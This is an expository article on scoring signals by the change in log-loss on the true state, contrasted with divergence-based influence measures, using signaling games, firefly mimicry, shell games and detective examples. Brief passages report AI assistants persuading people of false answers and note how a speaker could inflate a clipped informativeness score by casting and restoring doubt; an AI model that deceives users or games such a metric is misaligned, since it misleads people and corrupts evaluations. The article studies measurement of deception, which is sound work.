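# Telling informing from deceiving by measuring the accuracy of the beliefs a signal produces

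## What an accuracy-based measure adds to a measure of influence

A message can move someone's beliefs towards the truth or away from it. Many well-known measures of communication record how much a message changes its audience, whatever the direction. An accuracy-based measure records whether beliefs became more or less accurate, and by how much, by comparing the probability someone assigns to the correct answer before and after the message. Philosophers have worked on such measures mostly to define deception, in animals as well as people, and the measures are now also used to test AI systems that talk to people and change their minds.

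### Senders, receivers and states

The usual model is a game that the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1969. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal, then chooses an act whose payoff depends on the state. Skyrms and Barrett illustrate the game with a phone call in *Propositional content in signals* (2019). A husband who is going to meet his wife calls to ask whether it is raining at the meeting place, and he takes an umbrella if she says it is.

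In Lewis's version, the two players want the same thing. In other versions their interests can differ, and the sender may then do better by leaving the receiver with an inaccurate picture of the world. The players need not be people. A signal can be a firefly's flash, a bacterium's chemical trace, a sentence or a whole conversation.

A state is one of the possible answers to the question at hand. The states are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so exactly one is the true state. The receiver's probabilities over the states are called the prior before the signal and the posterior after it.

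Log-loss is a penalty for having given the true state too little probability. It is minus the logarithm of that probability, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Someone who gave the true state a probability of 1 has a log-loss of 0, someone who gave it 0.5 has a log-loss of 1 bit, and every further halving costs another bit. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* has the same formula under the name surprisal, for how unexpected an event is to someone who had given it that probability. So log-loss is roughly the surprise in store for the receiver on learning the truth. The accuracy gain of a signal is the fall in log-loss that it causes:

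$$\text{accuracy gain} = \log_2 \frac{\text{posterior of the true state}}{\text{prior of the true state}}$$

A negative gain means that the receiver ended up further from the truth.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or divergence for short, is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If $p_i$ is the prior of state $i$ and $q_i$ is its posterior, the divergence from prior to posterior is

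$$D = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

This is zero if the signal changed nothing and positive otherwise. The formula has no term for which state is true.

### Measures of how far something moved

Divergence from prior to posterior is a common way to measure influence. For Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, a draft of his 2010 book, the natural measure of the information in a signal is how much it changes probabilities. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, gives the formula from the finished book, which is the divergence above. Researchers who study attention and curiosity call the same quantity Bayesian surprise. *Novelty or Surprise?* traces it to Itti and Baldi, who proposed a unit for it, the "wow", equal to a twofold change in the probability of a single hypothesis. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* uses it to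 represent the novelty of an observation, and it correlates with how surprised people are by new stimuli.

Other measures track words or actions instead of beliefs. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) introduces semantic transfer entropy, which uses a language model's probabilities to estimate how strongly one speaker in a conversation influences another. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained game-playing AI agents with a bonus for influencing other agents' actions. To compute the bonus, an agent works out how its neighbour would have responded to each of the other actions it could have taken, then averages the results to describe the neighbour's behaviour without regard to the agent's choice. The bonus is the divergence between what the neighbour is likely to do given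 the agent's actual action and that average.

These measures of influence are suitable for many purposes. Finding out who dominates a conversation, or what will catch a viewer's eye, doesn't require knowing what is true. The measures become a problem when they are used to judge how informative a speaker was. Persuasion rates have the same problem, because an overall rate combines persuasion toward true answers with persuasion toward false ones. In one result from the small experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants persuaded people of false answers slightly more often than of true ones.

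### One phone call, two possible answers

Suppose it is raining at the meeting place, and the husband starts with no idea either way, so his prior for rain is 0.5. His probability of rain goes up to 0.9 if his wife says "rain" and down to 0.1 if she says "dry".

| | She says "rain" | She says "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for rain | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Posterior for rain | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Divergence from prior to posterior | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
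| Log-loss before the call | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Log-loss after the call | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Accuracy gain | +0.85 bits | −2.32 bits |

The divergence after "rain" is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53. It is the same after "dry", which only swaps the two terms. The accuracy gains have opposite signs. They also differ in size, although his probability of rain moved by 0.4 in both cases, because each gain depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the probability of the true state by 1.8, while going from 0.5 to 0.1 divides it by 5.

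Each logarithm in the sum is the gain in accuracy that the answer would bring if a particular state were true. The divergence is the average of these gains, weighted by the receiver's posterior. So the husband, going by his new probabilities, should expect to have gained 0.53 bits of accuracy from the call, whether the answer was right or wrong.

Measuring her influence on his actions can also fail to distinguish informing from deceiving. Suppose he takes the umbrella with a probability equal to his probability of rain, and his wife was equally likely to give either answer. He then takes it half the time, averaged over her two answers. The formula that Jaques and colleagues use gives her 0.53 bits of influence for either answer, even though one of them probably leaves him in the rain without an umbrella.

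Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence another non-cooperatively. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes their bonus as rewarding the effect on others regardless of whether the targets benefit. In the games Jaques and colleagues used, however, influence mostly came with useful information. One agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movement that there was an apple out of view. They also give a reason to expect this when agents have an explicit message channel. The listener learns how to act only from its own rewards, so it should learn to ignore messages that do not help it, and any message that still changes its behaviour should be useful. This is plausible for a listener with many rounds of feedback. But the protection comes from the listener's training, not from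 the formula for the bonus, so a person who hears a claim once and never learns whether it was true does not have it.

Divergence can measure inaccuracy as well as influence if it is measured from the truth instead of from the prior, as Godfrey-Smith does. Suppose there are three states, the second is the true one, and the posterior is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The truth as a set of probabilities is then (0, 1, 0). The false states have a weight of zero in the divergence and drop out, which leaves −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit, the same as the log-loss.

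### From false beliefs to the wrong direction

The husband's score of −2.32 bits would be the same whether his wife lied, looked out of the wrong window or misheard the question. Philosophers have usually wanted to separate such cases. The traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) contrasts this with the dictionary definition, which is just causing someone to believe what is false. The dictionary definition is too broad, because it counts a white object that looks red in a certain light as deceiving. It also counts Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning David Lewis, and leaves him expecting a talk on C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers therefore reserve "deceive" for intentional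 cases and use "mislead" for both intentional and unintentional ones.

Unlike lying, deceiving also has to succeed. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but on the traditional definition deception requires the victim to have a false belief. It therefore makes more sense to look for deception in the receiver's beliefs than in the literal truth of the sender's words.

The traditional definition of deception is still too narrow for many signals, and Fallis and Lewis give two reasons in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. First, signals often shift a probability without producing an outright belief. A big bet in poker may not convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, but it can create enough doubt to make the opponent fold. Second, many deceptive signals are unintentional. Some insects evolved an appearance that misleads their predators or prey, but they probably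 have no thoughts about what another animal believes.

Brian Skyrms had already noticed in the 2008 draft that a large amount of information does not guarantee success. Suppose the wife always uses one code word for rain and another for dry weather, but the husband has them backwards. Her words distinguish the states perfectly and determine his act completely, so they carry the maximum information about both the state and his act. Yet he gets wet whenever it rains and carries an umbrella on every dry day. Skyrms suggests that in such a case the signal has failed to convey information, or has perhaps conveyed misinformation. In the draft, Skyrms counts a signal as successful when the receiver acts as he would if he could see the state for himself.

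In Skyrms's 2010 book, a signal carries misinformation if it moves the probability of a state "in the wrong direction", by lowering the probability of the true state or raising that of a false one. This test covers the poker player because it doesn't require outright belief. The account also covers the insects because Skyrms replaces intention with a condition about systematic benefit to the sender. With only two states, lowering the probability of the true one is the same as raising that of the false one, but with three or more, a signal can raise the probability of a false state without lowering that of the true one. This creates a problem for the part of the test about false states.

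The accuracy gain measures how much a signal raises or lowers the probability of the true state. As Martínez explains in *Deception as Cooperation*, Skyrms defines the information in a signal "in favor of" a state as the logarithm of the state's probability given the signal, minus the logarithm of its probability without the signal. For the true state, this is exactly the accuracy gain. Skyrms then averages over all the states to get the amount of information in the signal, and this average doesn't depend on which state was true. Fallis and Lewis remark that it would have made sense for him to use the logarithmic rule in his account of misleading signals, which would make a signal misleading if and only if it lowers the probability of the true state. Zack Davis's forum post *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* starts from this version, replacing false belief with a fall in the logarithm of the true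 state's probability.

### What a user has to choose

The scores for the phone call depended on five choices, and anyone who applies the measure has to make them.

- The question. The states were rain and dry. If drizzle and downpour were separate states, or if the question were how long the rain would last, the same call could get a different score.
- The scoring rule. Log-loss is one way to grade probabilities against the truth. The main alternative is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth values, with 1 for the true state and 0 for the others.
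- The baseline. The table compares the husband's posterior with what he believed before he rang. It could also have used what he would have believed if his wife had not picked up, or what he would have believed after the most helpful answer she could have given.
- The receiver. The probabilities can be those of the actual husband, with whatever trust he has in his wife, or those of an ideal listener who knows how often she says "dry" when it is raining.
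- The source of truth. Someone has to find out, other than by asking her, whether it was raining.

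## Computing the change in log-loss

With those choices made, the calculation is short.

1. List the states, ideally before collecting any data.
2. Record the receiver's probability for each state before the signal.
3. Record the probabilities again after the signal.
4. Find out which state is the true one.
5. Divide the posterior of the true state by its prior, and take the logarithm to base 2.

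The result depends only on the true state's probabilities, but recording the others is useful because the true state may not be known until later and any average over states uses them all.

Suppose the husband on the phone distinguishes drizzle from a downpour, and his wife says "It's raining".

| | Dry | Drizzle | Downpour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Posterior | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
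| Accuracy gain if this is the true state | −2.32 bits | +0.74 bits | +1.00 bit |

With rain as a single state, the gain was 0.85 bits in any kind of rain. Splitting rain into drizzle and downpour makes the gain smaller for drizzle and larger for a downpour, because her words also made him think it more likely than he had before that any rain would be a downpour.

Nobody can gain more than their starting log-loss, but there is no limit to how much they can lose. Someone who starts by assigning the truth a probability of 0.5 can gain at most 1 bit.

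With several receivers, one option is to add up their gains. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, do this for teams of AI agents that each see part of a table of ratings and must find the best of four options. A program calculates the probability each agent should give to the best option, given the ratings it has seen or heard about. If a message raises that probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, each gains 1 bit and the message is worth 2 bits. However, a positive total doesn't guarantee that every listener gained.

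### Adding up a conversation

Gains add up over successive messages. Let $b_0$ be the receiver's prior for the true state, and $b_1, b_2, \dots, b_n$ the probabilities after each of $n$ messages. Then

$$\log_2\frac{b_n}{b_0} = \log_2\frac{b_1}{b_0} + \log_2\frac{b_2}{b_1} + \dots + \log_2\frac{b_n}{b_{n-1}}$$

Every intermediate probability appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. The total change in log-loss over a conversation therefore depends only on the receiver's initial and final probabilities.

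McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* illustrates this way of counting with a game of guessing a number from 1 to 1,024 by asking yes-or-no questions. A question that halves the possibilities doubles the probability of the actual number, a gain of 1 bit, so ten such questions gain 10 bits and identify the number. Asking first whether the number is above 256 is riskier. A "no" gains 2 bits, but a "yes" gains only 0.415 bits and is three times as likely, so the average gain is 0.81 bits.

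Some prediction markets pay their traders by the same formula. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who changes the market's probability for the eventual outcome from $p$ to $p'$ receives $b \log(p'/p)$, where the constant $b$ sets the size of the stakes. As *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) explains, each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score, so the organiser has to cover only the last one. If the market initially gives $N$ outcomes equal probability, the organiser can't lose more than $b \log N$, however many trades take place. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rule to reward evidence as well as forecasts, and proves that the organiser's loss stays bounded.

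In AI training, additivity removes the incentive to add redundant steps. *CIGPO* (2026) rewards an agent for each piece of evidence it reads, using the change in the log probability that a fixed language model gives to the correct answer. A step that doesn't change this probability earns nothing. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *TRACE* about a related reward. Its step-by-step credits also add up to a total that depends only on the start and end points, so redundant steps cannot inflate it.

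Adjusting the scores of individual messages can easily break this property. Suppose that over three messages the receiver's probability for the true state goes from 0.5 to 0.9, down to 0.6 and up to 0.95. The gains are 0.85, −0.58 and 0.66 bits, which add up to 0.93. Counting negative gains as zero raises the total to 1.51 bits, but a receiver who starts at 0.5 can gain at most 1 bit.

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, set negative gains to zero when they train models to play Twenty Questions, because they don't want to punish a temporary fall in confidence. This version trained better than the alternatives they tried. They also penalise long games, which limits the scope for padding. If a measure of how informative a speaker was used the same adjustment, the speaker could raise their score without limit by repeatedly casting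 doubt on a true answer and then restoring confidence in it.

If the final beliefs are the same, the order of the messages doesn't affect the total, but it does affect each message's share. Say the wife mentions that it is raining and that people outside have their umbrellas up. The first remark alone would take her husband from 0.5 to 0.9, the second alone would take him to 0.8, and both together take him to 0.95. Then "It's raining" is worth 0.85 bits if it comes first and 0.25 bits if it comes second. If she says both things in one sentence, they have no order, so any division of the credit is a convention. Chen and colleagues first measure how much the value of the whole message would fall without each statement, then rescale the positive contributions so that the shares add up to the total. Where that doesn't work, and the message has no more than six statements, they use the Shapley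 allocation, which averages a statement's contribution over all possible orders of the statements.

Log-loss also adds up across questions, which the Brier score does not. The log-loss on a combined question is the log-loss on the first part plus the log-loss on the second part given the answer to the first. McCutcheon's example is a knockout tournament with 64 competitors, which can unfold in $2^{63}$ ways, too many for anyone to write down a probability for each. A forecaster who gives probabilities for the 63 matches, round by round, has still supplied enough to compute the log-loss for the whole tournament.

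### The average gain and the divergence

The score on one occasion depends partly on luck, since the same signal can help in one state and hurt in another. To judge a signal over many uses, one can average the gain over the states that really hold when the sender uses it. Let $r_i$ be the frequency of state $i$ on those occasions, $p_i$ the receiver's prior and $q_i$ the posterior. Write $D(a, b)$ for the divergence $\sum_i a_i \log_2 (a_i / b_i)$. Putting $r_i$ into both the numerator and the denominator gives

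$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average gain} &= \sum_i r_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i} \\
&= \sum_i r_i \log_2 \frac{r_i}{p_i} - \sum_i r_i \log_2 \frac{r_i}{q_i} \\
&= D(r, p) - D(r, q)
\end{aligned}$$

The first term measures how far the prior was from the real frequencies, and the second measures how far the posterior is from them. The signal therefore helps on average if it brings the receiver's probabilities closer to the real frequencies.

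A calibrated receiver's posterior matches those frequencies, so $q = r$. The second term is then zero, and the average gain is $D(q, p)$, the divergence from prior to posterior, which is never negative. Any other posterior makes the second term positive and so does worse on average, which makes log-loss a strictly proper scoring rule in the terminology of *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024). *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) has the same result for an expert who replaces an existing forecast. If the new forecast is the correct distribution, the expected improvement in the logarithmic score is the divergence between the old and new forecasts.

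Uncalibrated receivers, like the husband, also expect to have gained $D(q, p)$, because they use their own posterior $q$ in place of $r$. So feeling that one has learned something is only weak evidence that one has.

Now suppose it is raining on only 40% of the occasions when the wife says "rain", while the husband still goes from 0.5 to 0.9. He gains 0.85 bits on 40% of these occasions and loses 2.32 bits on the other 60%, for an average of −1.05 bits. The divergence from prior to posterior is still 0.53 bits. The formula gives the same average change, since his prior was 0.03 bits from the real frequencies and his posterior is 1.08 bits from them. A calibrated husband would have lowered his probability of rain to 0.4 and gained 0.03 bits on average.

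A signal that points the right way can still do harm if the receiver overreacts to it. If it were raining on 60% of the occasions when she says "rain", her saying so would be real evidence of rain, but a husband who raised his probability of rain to 0.9 would lose 0.42 bits on average. He would break even if it were raining on about 73% of those occasions.

Forecasters have a more general version of this sum, which *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) credits to Bröcker. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), the expected score of a forecast equals its uncertainty, minus its resolution, plus its reliability. For log-loss, the uncertainty is the average loss of someone who always forecasts the overall frequencies. The resolution is the average of $D(r, p)$ over all the forecasts, where $p$ is the overall frequencies.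 The reliability is the average of $D(r, q)$. Despite its name, it goes up as the forecasts become less reliable.

If the receiver's prior matches the overall frequencies, the average gain over all of a sender's signals is the resolution minus the reliability term. Reporting the two terms separately is useful because a low average gain can come from vague signals that the audience reads correctly or from precise signals that the audience reads badly, and these problems have different remedies.

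### How a signal can mislead a calibrated receiver

Calibration protects receivers on average but not on every occasion. Fallis and Lewis imagine a species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, in equal numbers. A male can't see which type a female is. She sends him a signal about her type, and he then decides where to mate.

In Fallis and Lewis's Signaling System 1.2, terrestrial females send "I am terrestrial" 7/9 of the time and "I am amphibious" 2/9 of the time. Amphibious females do the reverse, and purely aquatic females always send "I am purely aquatic". The males respond as well as they can, as if they knew these proportions. Evolution or learning could produce this behavior.

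A male who receives "I am terrestrial" changes his probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0). If the female is terrestrial, he gains log₂(7/3), or 1.22 bits. If she is amphibious, he loses 0.58 bits. Since 7/9 of the females who send this signal are terrestrial, his average gain is 0.82 bits, the same as the divergence. He makes no mistake in either case, but when the female is amphibious, his beliefs are less accurate than they were before she signalled. Whether she benefits from this is a separate question that bears on whether the signal is deceptive.

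Counting 27 encounters, nine with each type of female, shows how this happens. The signal "I am terrestrial" occurs in nine of them, seven with terrestrial females and two with amphibious ones. Receiving it therefore rules out the other 18: seven with amphibious females, two with terrestrial females and all nine with aquatic females. If the female is amphibious, the signal rules out seven of the nine encounters with the true type (78%) but only 11 of the 18 with the false types (61%), so the true type makes up a smaller share of the remaining encounters.

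Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information*, analyse information in general in these terms. They call the ruling out of false possibilities an informative exclusion, and the ruling out of part of the true one a misinformative exclusion. For a calibrated receiver, Bayes' theorem also gives a second formula for the gain:

$$\log_2 \frac{\Pr(\text{state} \mid \text{signal})}{\Pr(\text{state})} = \log_2 \frac{\Pr(\text{signal} \mid \text{state})}{\Pr(\text{signal})}$$

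So a signal misleads a calibrated receiver exactly when senders use it less often in the true state than overall. Amphibious females send "I am terrestrial" 2/9 of the time, while all females together send it 1/3 of the time, so the signal misleads a calibrated receiver when an amphibious female sends it. We can therefore score a signal for a calibrated receiver from records of what senders say in each state, without measuring anyone's beliefs.

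Information theorists call the quantity in this equation pointwise mutual information. Martínez notes that it is also Skyrms's information "in favor of" a state, and that text-analysis software uses it widely. Finn and Lizier call an event with a negative value misinformative, and according to *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013), "misinformation" is the common name for negative values. Misinformation in this sense can be a true statement, or an event that isn't a statement.

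Pointwise mutual information calculates both of its probabilities from how often states and signals occur together, whereas the accuracy gain uses the receiver's probabilities. Finn and Lizier describe misinformation as a purely pointwise phenomenon, because the average information from an event is never negative. The average accuracy gain is also never negative for a calibrated receiver, but the husband who trusted his wife too much lost 1.05 bits on average.

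### Judging one signal or a whole policy

The same behaviour in System 1.2 can get several scores, depending on what one is judging.

| What is judged | Average gain for the male |
|---|---|
| An amphibious female's signal "I am terrestrial" | −0.58 bits |
| The signal "I am terrestrial", over all females who send it | +0.82 bits |
| All the signals that amphibious females send | +0.82 bits |
| All the signals that all females send | +1.08 bits |

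The choice can reverse the ranking of two policies. Fallis and Lewis also describe a Signaling System 1.1, in which terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and purely aquatic females have another. The male always gains 0.58 bits from the shared signal and 1.58 bits from the other, so he never loses accuracy, and his average gain is 0.92 bits. System 1.2 misleads males in about 15% of encounters but gives them a higher average gain, so it is better by that measure but worse for someone who wants to avoid misleading signals.

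Martínez argues for judging the whole policy. On his view, the sender and the receiver jointly build a channel that connects states to acts, and an individual signal is only a means to that end. One of his examples is a policy that he regards as a fair compromise between the two players' interests. It nevertheless includes a signal that takes the receiver from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.7, 0.3, 0), which costs 0.15 bits whenever the second state is the true one. (Martínez gives this loss as 0.106, using natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.)

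A signal can't be scored in isolation, as Fallis and Lewis point out for signals whose meaning is conventional. The policy determines how a calibrated receiver's probabilities change. If every female always sent "I am terrestrial", the signal would carry no information and could not mislead a male who was used to it. But whether a change is towards the truth still depends on the state, and a male who meets one amphibious female gets −0.58 bits, whatever the average over other encounters.

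The single-signal score seems right for judging a complaint about a particular statement, and the policy average for choosing between two advisers or two versions of a chatbot. The policy average is more informative when reported with the share of cases in which the receiver lost accuracy, because a small average gain could come from many small gains or from a mix of large gains and large losses.

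### Zero and near-zero probabilities

If a receiver's posterior for the true state is zero, the log-loss is infinite and the gain is minus infinity. One such case in a sample of thousands makes the average gain minus infinity. If only the prior is zero, the gain is plus infinity, and if both are zero, it is undefined.

Zeros are common in real data. People who answer in whole percentages may write 0 when they mean "very unlikely". If an experimenter estimates a language model's probabilities by asking it the same question 20 times, any answer that never comes up gets a probability of zero. The zero in System 1.2 is harmless only because purely aquatic females never send "I am terrestrial". If one sent it by accident, the male's loss would be infinite.

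The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the logarithmic rule makes a mistaken zero "an unforgivable sin". McCutcheon thinks the infinite penalty is reasonable, because someone who really gave an actual event no chance would be willing to bet against it over and over, and would lose every time. Any probability above zero gets a finite penalty, which is only about 40 bits for giving the truth one chance in a trillion. This is a good reply if the person meant zero, but it doesn't help much when the zero comes from how the experimenter collected the data, as with a rounded answer or a small sample.

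Selten also thought the rule too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. People seldom have a good reason to choose 10⁻¹⁰ over 10⁻⁵, yet the resulting losses differ by 16.6 bits if the event happens. McCutcheon replies that such events are too rare for this to matter much on average. If a coin lands neither heads nor tails once in 100,000 tosses, a forecaster who gave that outcome a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ loses less than 0.0002 bits per toss from the error.

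That holds over a very large number of tosses, but a typical experiment is small. Suppose that 99 out of 100 people go from 0.5 to 0.9 on the true answer, and the last person becomes almost certain that it is false. The average gain is 0.68 bits if that person ends up at 10⁻⁵, and 0.52 bits if they end up at 10⁻¹⁰. A quarter of the measured effect would depend on the difference between those two probabilities, which hardly anyone can reliably tell apart.

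Very small priors have the opposite effect. A receiver whose probability for the true state rises from one in a million to one in a thousand gains about 10 bits but still thinks that state is almost certainly false. A receiver who goes from 0.5 to 0.999 gains slightly less than 1 bit. For this reason, Tao and colleagues train with a reward based on the proportion of the remaining log-loss that each step removes, rather than on the raw gain. Leaving aside a small constant in their formula, the first receiver's log-loss falls by half and the second's by a factor of almost 700. This reward suits an agent that has to reach a final answer, but it no longer measures bits gained.

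The usual remedy for zeros is to set a minimum probability. Chen and colleagues treat anything below 10⁻⁴ as 10⁻⁴, which caps the log-loss at 13.3 bits. Gains still add up over a conversation, because the adjustment applies to the probabilities, not the gains. But changes below the minimum disappear, so someone could lower a listener's probability for the true answer from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ without changing the score. The adjusted probabilities may also add up to more than 1. And the score is no longer strictly proper, since someone who believes a state has a probability of 0.00005 does no worse by reporting zero and giving the difference to another state.

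Smoothing avoids the problem with the sum by mixing the receiver's probabilities with a small amount of a uniform distribution. With two states and a 1% mixture, a probability of 0 becomes 0.005 and a probability of 1 becomes 0.995. But this also changes every score a little. For example, a receiver who was certain and right now has a log-loss of 0.007 bits instead of 0.

Under either method, the size of the worst losses depends on a number the experimenter picked. If the last person in the group of 100 reports zero, a 1% mixture gives an average gain of 0.77 bits, and a 0.01% mixture gives 0.71. It is therefore better to choose the minimum or the mixture before seeing the data, to check whether the conclusion survives a different choice, and to report how many receivers gave the true state a probability of zero.

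## Scoring signals that are only partly true

A signal can rule out one wrong answer but leave the receiver leaning towards another, or replace a large mistake with a smaller one. Such signals are easy to score by accuracy gain, which depends only on the probability of the true state. Philosophers disagree about whether these scores are correct, and the disagreement matters whenever there are three or more states.

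### When a false state becomes more likely

Under Skyrms's 2010 test, a signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. Fallis and Lewis refute the part about false states with a shell game. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets a passer-by turn one over. She picks the third cup, which is empty, and her probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the ball is under the first cup, she now gives a higher probability to the false state in which it is under the second, so the empty cup is misleading under Skyrms's test. Yet she has learned one place where the ball isn't, and nothing that favours the second cup over the first, and her accuracy gain is 0.58 bits.

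The same thing happens whenever a signal eliminates a false state and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the probability of every remaining state rises, including any that are false.

Skyrms's test can also count both a shift in belief and its exact reversal as misleading. In the table below, the first of the three states is the true one.

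| Shift | Skyrms's test | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | misleading | +0.26 bits |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) back to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | misleading | −0.26 bits |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | misleading | +0.32 bits |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | not misleading | +0.58 bits |

The last row shows the combined effect of two shifts that the test counts as misleading. Two pieces of evidence can each mislead on their own and still help together, but as Fallis and Lewis note, this normally happens because the second piece doesn't mislead someone who already has the first. Here the test counts the second piece as misleading even for someone who already has the first.

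Fallis and Lewis therefore drop the clause about false states and count a signal as misleading if and only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. This definition gives a counterintuitive result for some fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. Once the males' responses reflect how often this happens, the signal raises the probability of both kinds of female in the same ratio and rules out only that neither is around. So a *Photuris* female who sends it doesn't mislead the male. Fallis and Lewis accept this result, although they agree that the signal seems deceptive. They think she is being sneaky but has only withheld part of the truth. The signal did mislead when the mimicry first began, because it made a *Photinus* female seem much more likely than a *Photuris* one.

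The repair also removes Skyrms's counterexample to Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible. Skyrms described a stable arrangement in which every signal was deceptive by his test, but each signal only rules out a false state.

### A case that divides the scores

To say that probabilities have become less accurate, one needs a measure of accuracy. The ones that philosophers discuss most are log-loss, the Brier score, which adds up squared errors, and the spherical score. If $t$ is the probability of the true state and $f_1, f_2, \dots$ are the probabilities of the false ones, then

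$$\text{spherical score} = 1 - \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + \sum_j f_j^2}}$$

All three scores are strictly proper, and lower is more accurate. With two states they always agree on whether a signal helped, because the false state's probability is $1-t$. They also agree about the shell game and every row of the table above. With three or more states they can disagree, because the Brier and spherical scores depend on how the receiver spreads the remaining probability over the false states, while log-loss doesn't.

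Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, describe a detective with three murder suspects. Tom did it, but the detective gives Tom a probability of 1/7 and Dick and Harry 3/7 each. Conclusive evidence then clears Harry but gives no information about the other two, so the detective's probabilities become 1/4 for Tom, 3/4 for Dick and 0 for Harry.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
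| Log-loss | 2.81 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Brier score | 1.102 | 1.125 |
| Spherical score | 0.771 | 0.684 |

Log-loss improves by 0.81 bits and the spherical score improves too, but the Brier score gets worse. Tom's contribution to the Brier score falls from 0.735 to 0.563, but the innocent suspects' contribution rises from 0.367 to 0.563, because the square of 3/4 is more than twice the square of 3/7.

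The effect is more striking with a longer list. Suppose the detective thinks each of ten innocent suspects is three times as likely to be guilty as the actual culprit, and the evidence clears them one at a time.

| Innocent suspects left | Log-loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.95 bits | 1.030 |
| 5 | 4.00 bits | 1.055 |
| 2 | 2.81 bits | 1.102 |
| 1 | 2.00 bits | 1.125 |
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 |

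By the Brier score, the detective gets further from the truth with every suspect cleared, until the last one.

Lewis and Fallis conclude that the Brier score doesn't measure accuracy, at least for comparing beliefs at different times. They propose a requirement called Elimination, under which accuracy should go up if evidence rules out a false state and leaves the probabilities of the others in the same ratios. Their main argument is that much of scientists' work is ruling out false hypotheses, and they seldom get to rule out all of them.

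A defender of the Brier score can reply that the detective was just unlucky. Evidence that helps on average often misleads in a particular case, as when a fair coin lands heads five times in a row. Lewis and Fallis point out that five heads favour a biased coin over a fair one, but the evidence that clears Harry doesn't favour Dick over Tom.

Log-loss meets the requirement only if it uses the probability of the true state alone. Some versions treat each state as a separate yes-or-no question and add up the log-losses. If the first state is true, going from (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) to (1/7, 6/7, 0) then raises the total from 5.49 to 5.61 bits, although the true state's probability almost doubles. Lewis and Fallis prove that this problem affects every strictly proper score that adds up continuous penalties, one for each state, and treats truth and falsity symmetrically.

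### Doubt piled onto one falsehood

Log-loss has the opposite problem. Suppose it is drizzling, and the husband on the phone gives 1/3 each to drizzle, dry weather and a downpour. His wife says "It's not exactly pouring", in a tone that makes him think it is probably dry. He now gives 1/3 to drizzle, 2/3 to dry weather and 0 to a downpour. His log-loss doesn't change, because drizzle is still at 1/3, even though he now favours a false option and had no favourite before. The Brier score worsens from 0.67 to 0.89, and the spherical score from 0.42 to 0.55.

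Some philosophers think log-loss gives the right answer. Brian Knab and Miriam Schoenfield argued in a 2015 blog post that only the total belief in falsehoods matters, however someone divides it up. Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, disagrees. He compares someone who is certain of one false answer with someone who spreads the same belief evenly over several. Neither gives the truth any probability, but the second at least gives each falsehood very little. On this view, the Brier score is also right about the detective, because clearing Harry did some good but the new confidence in Dick did more harm.

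Lewis and Fallis grant that concentrating belief on one falsehood can reduce accuracy, but they think the Brier score gives this too much weight. The spherical score is a compromise, since it gets worse in the husband's case and improves in the detective's. Their requirement still has the uncomfortable consequence that someone who goes from (0.001, 0.4995, 0.4995) to (0.002, 0.998, 0) counts as having made progress. Log-loss improves by one bit, even though the person is now almost certain of something false.

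They defend this verdict by comparing ratios. The true state and the surviving false one have both become about twice as likely, so the evidence was neutral between them. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, replies that one could compare differences instead. When the detective clears Harry, Tom's probability rises by 0.11 and Dick's by 0.32, so by that measure the evidence favoured Dick.

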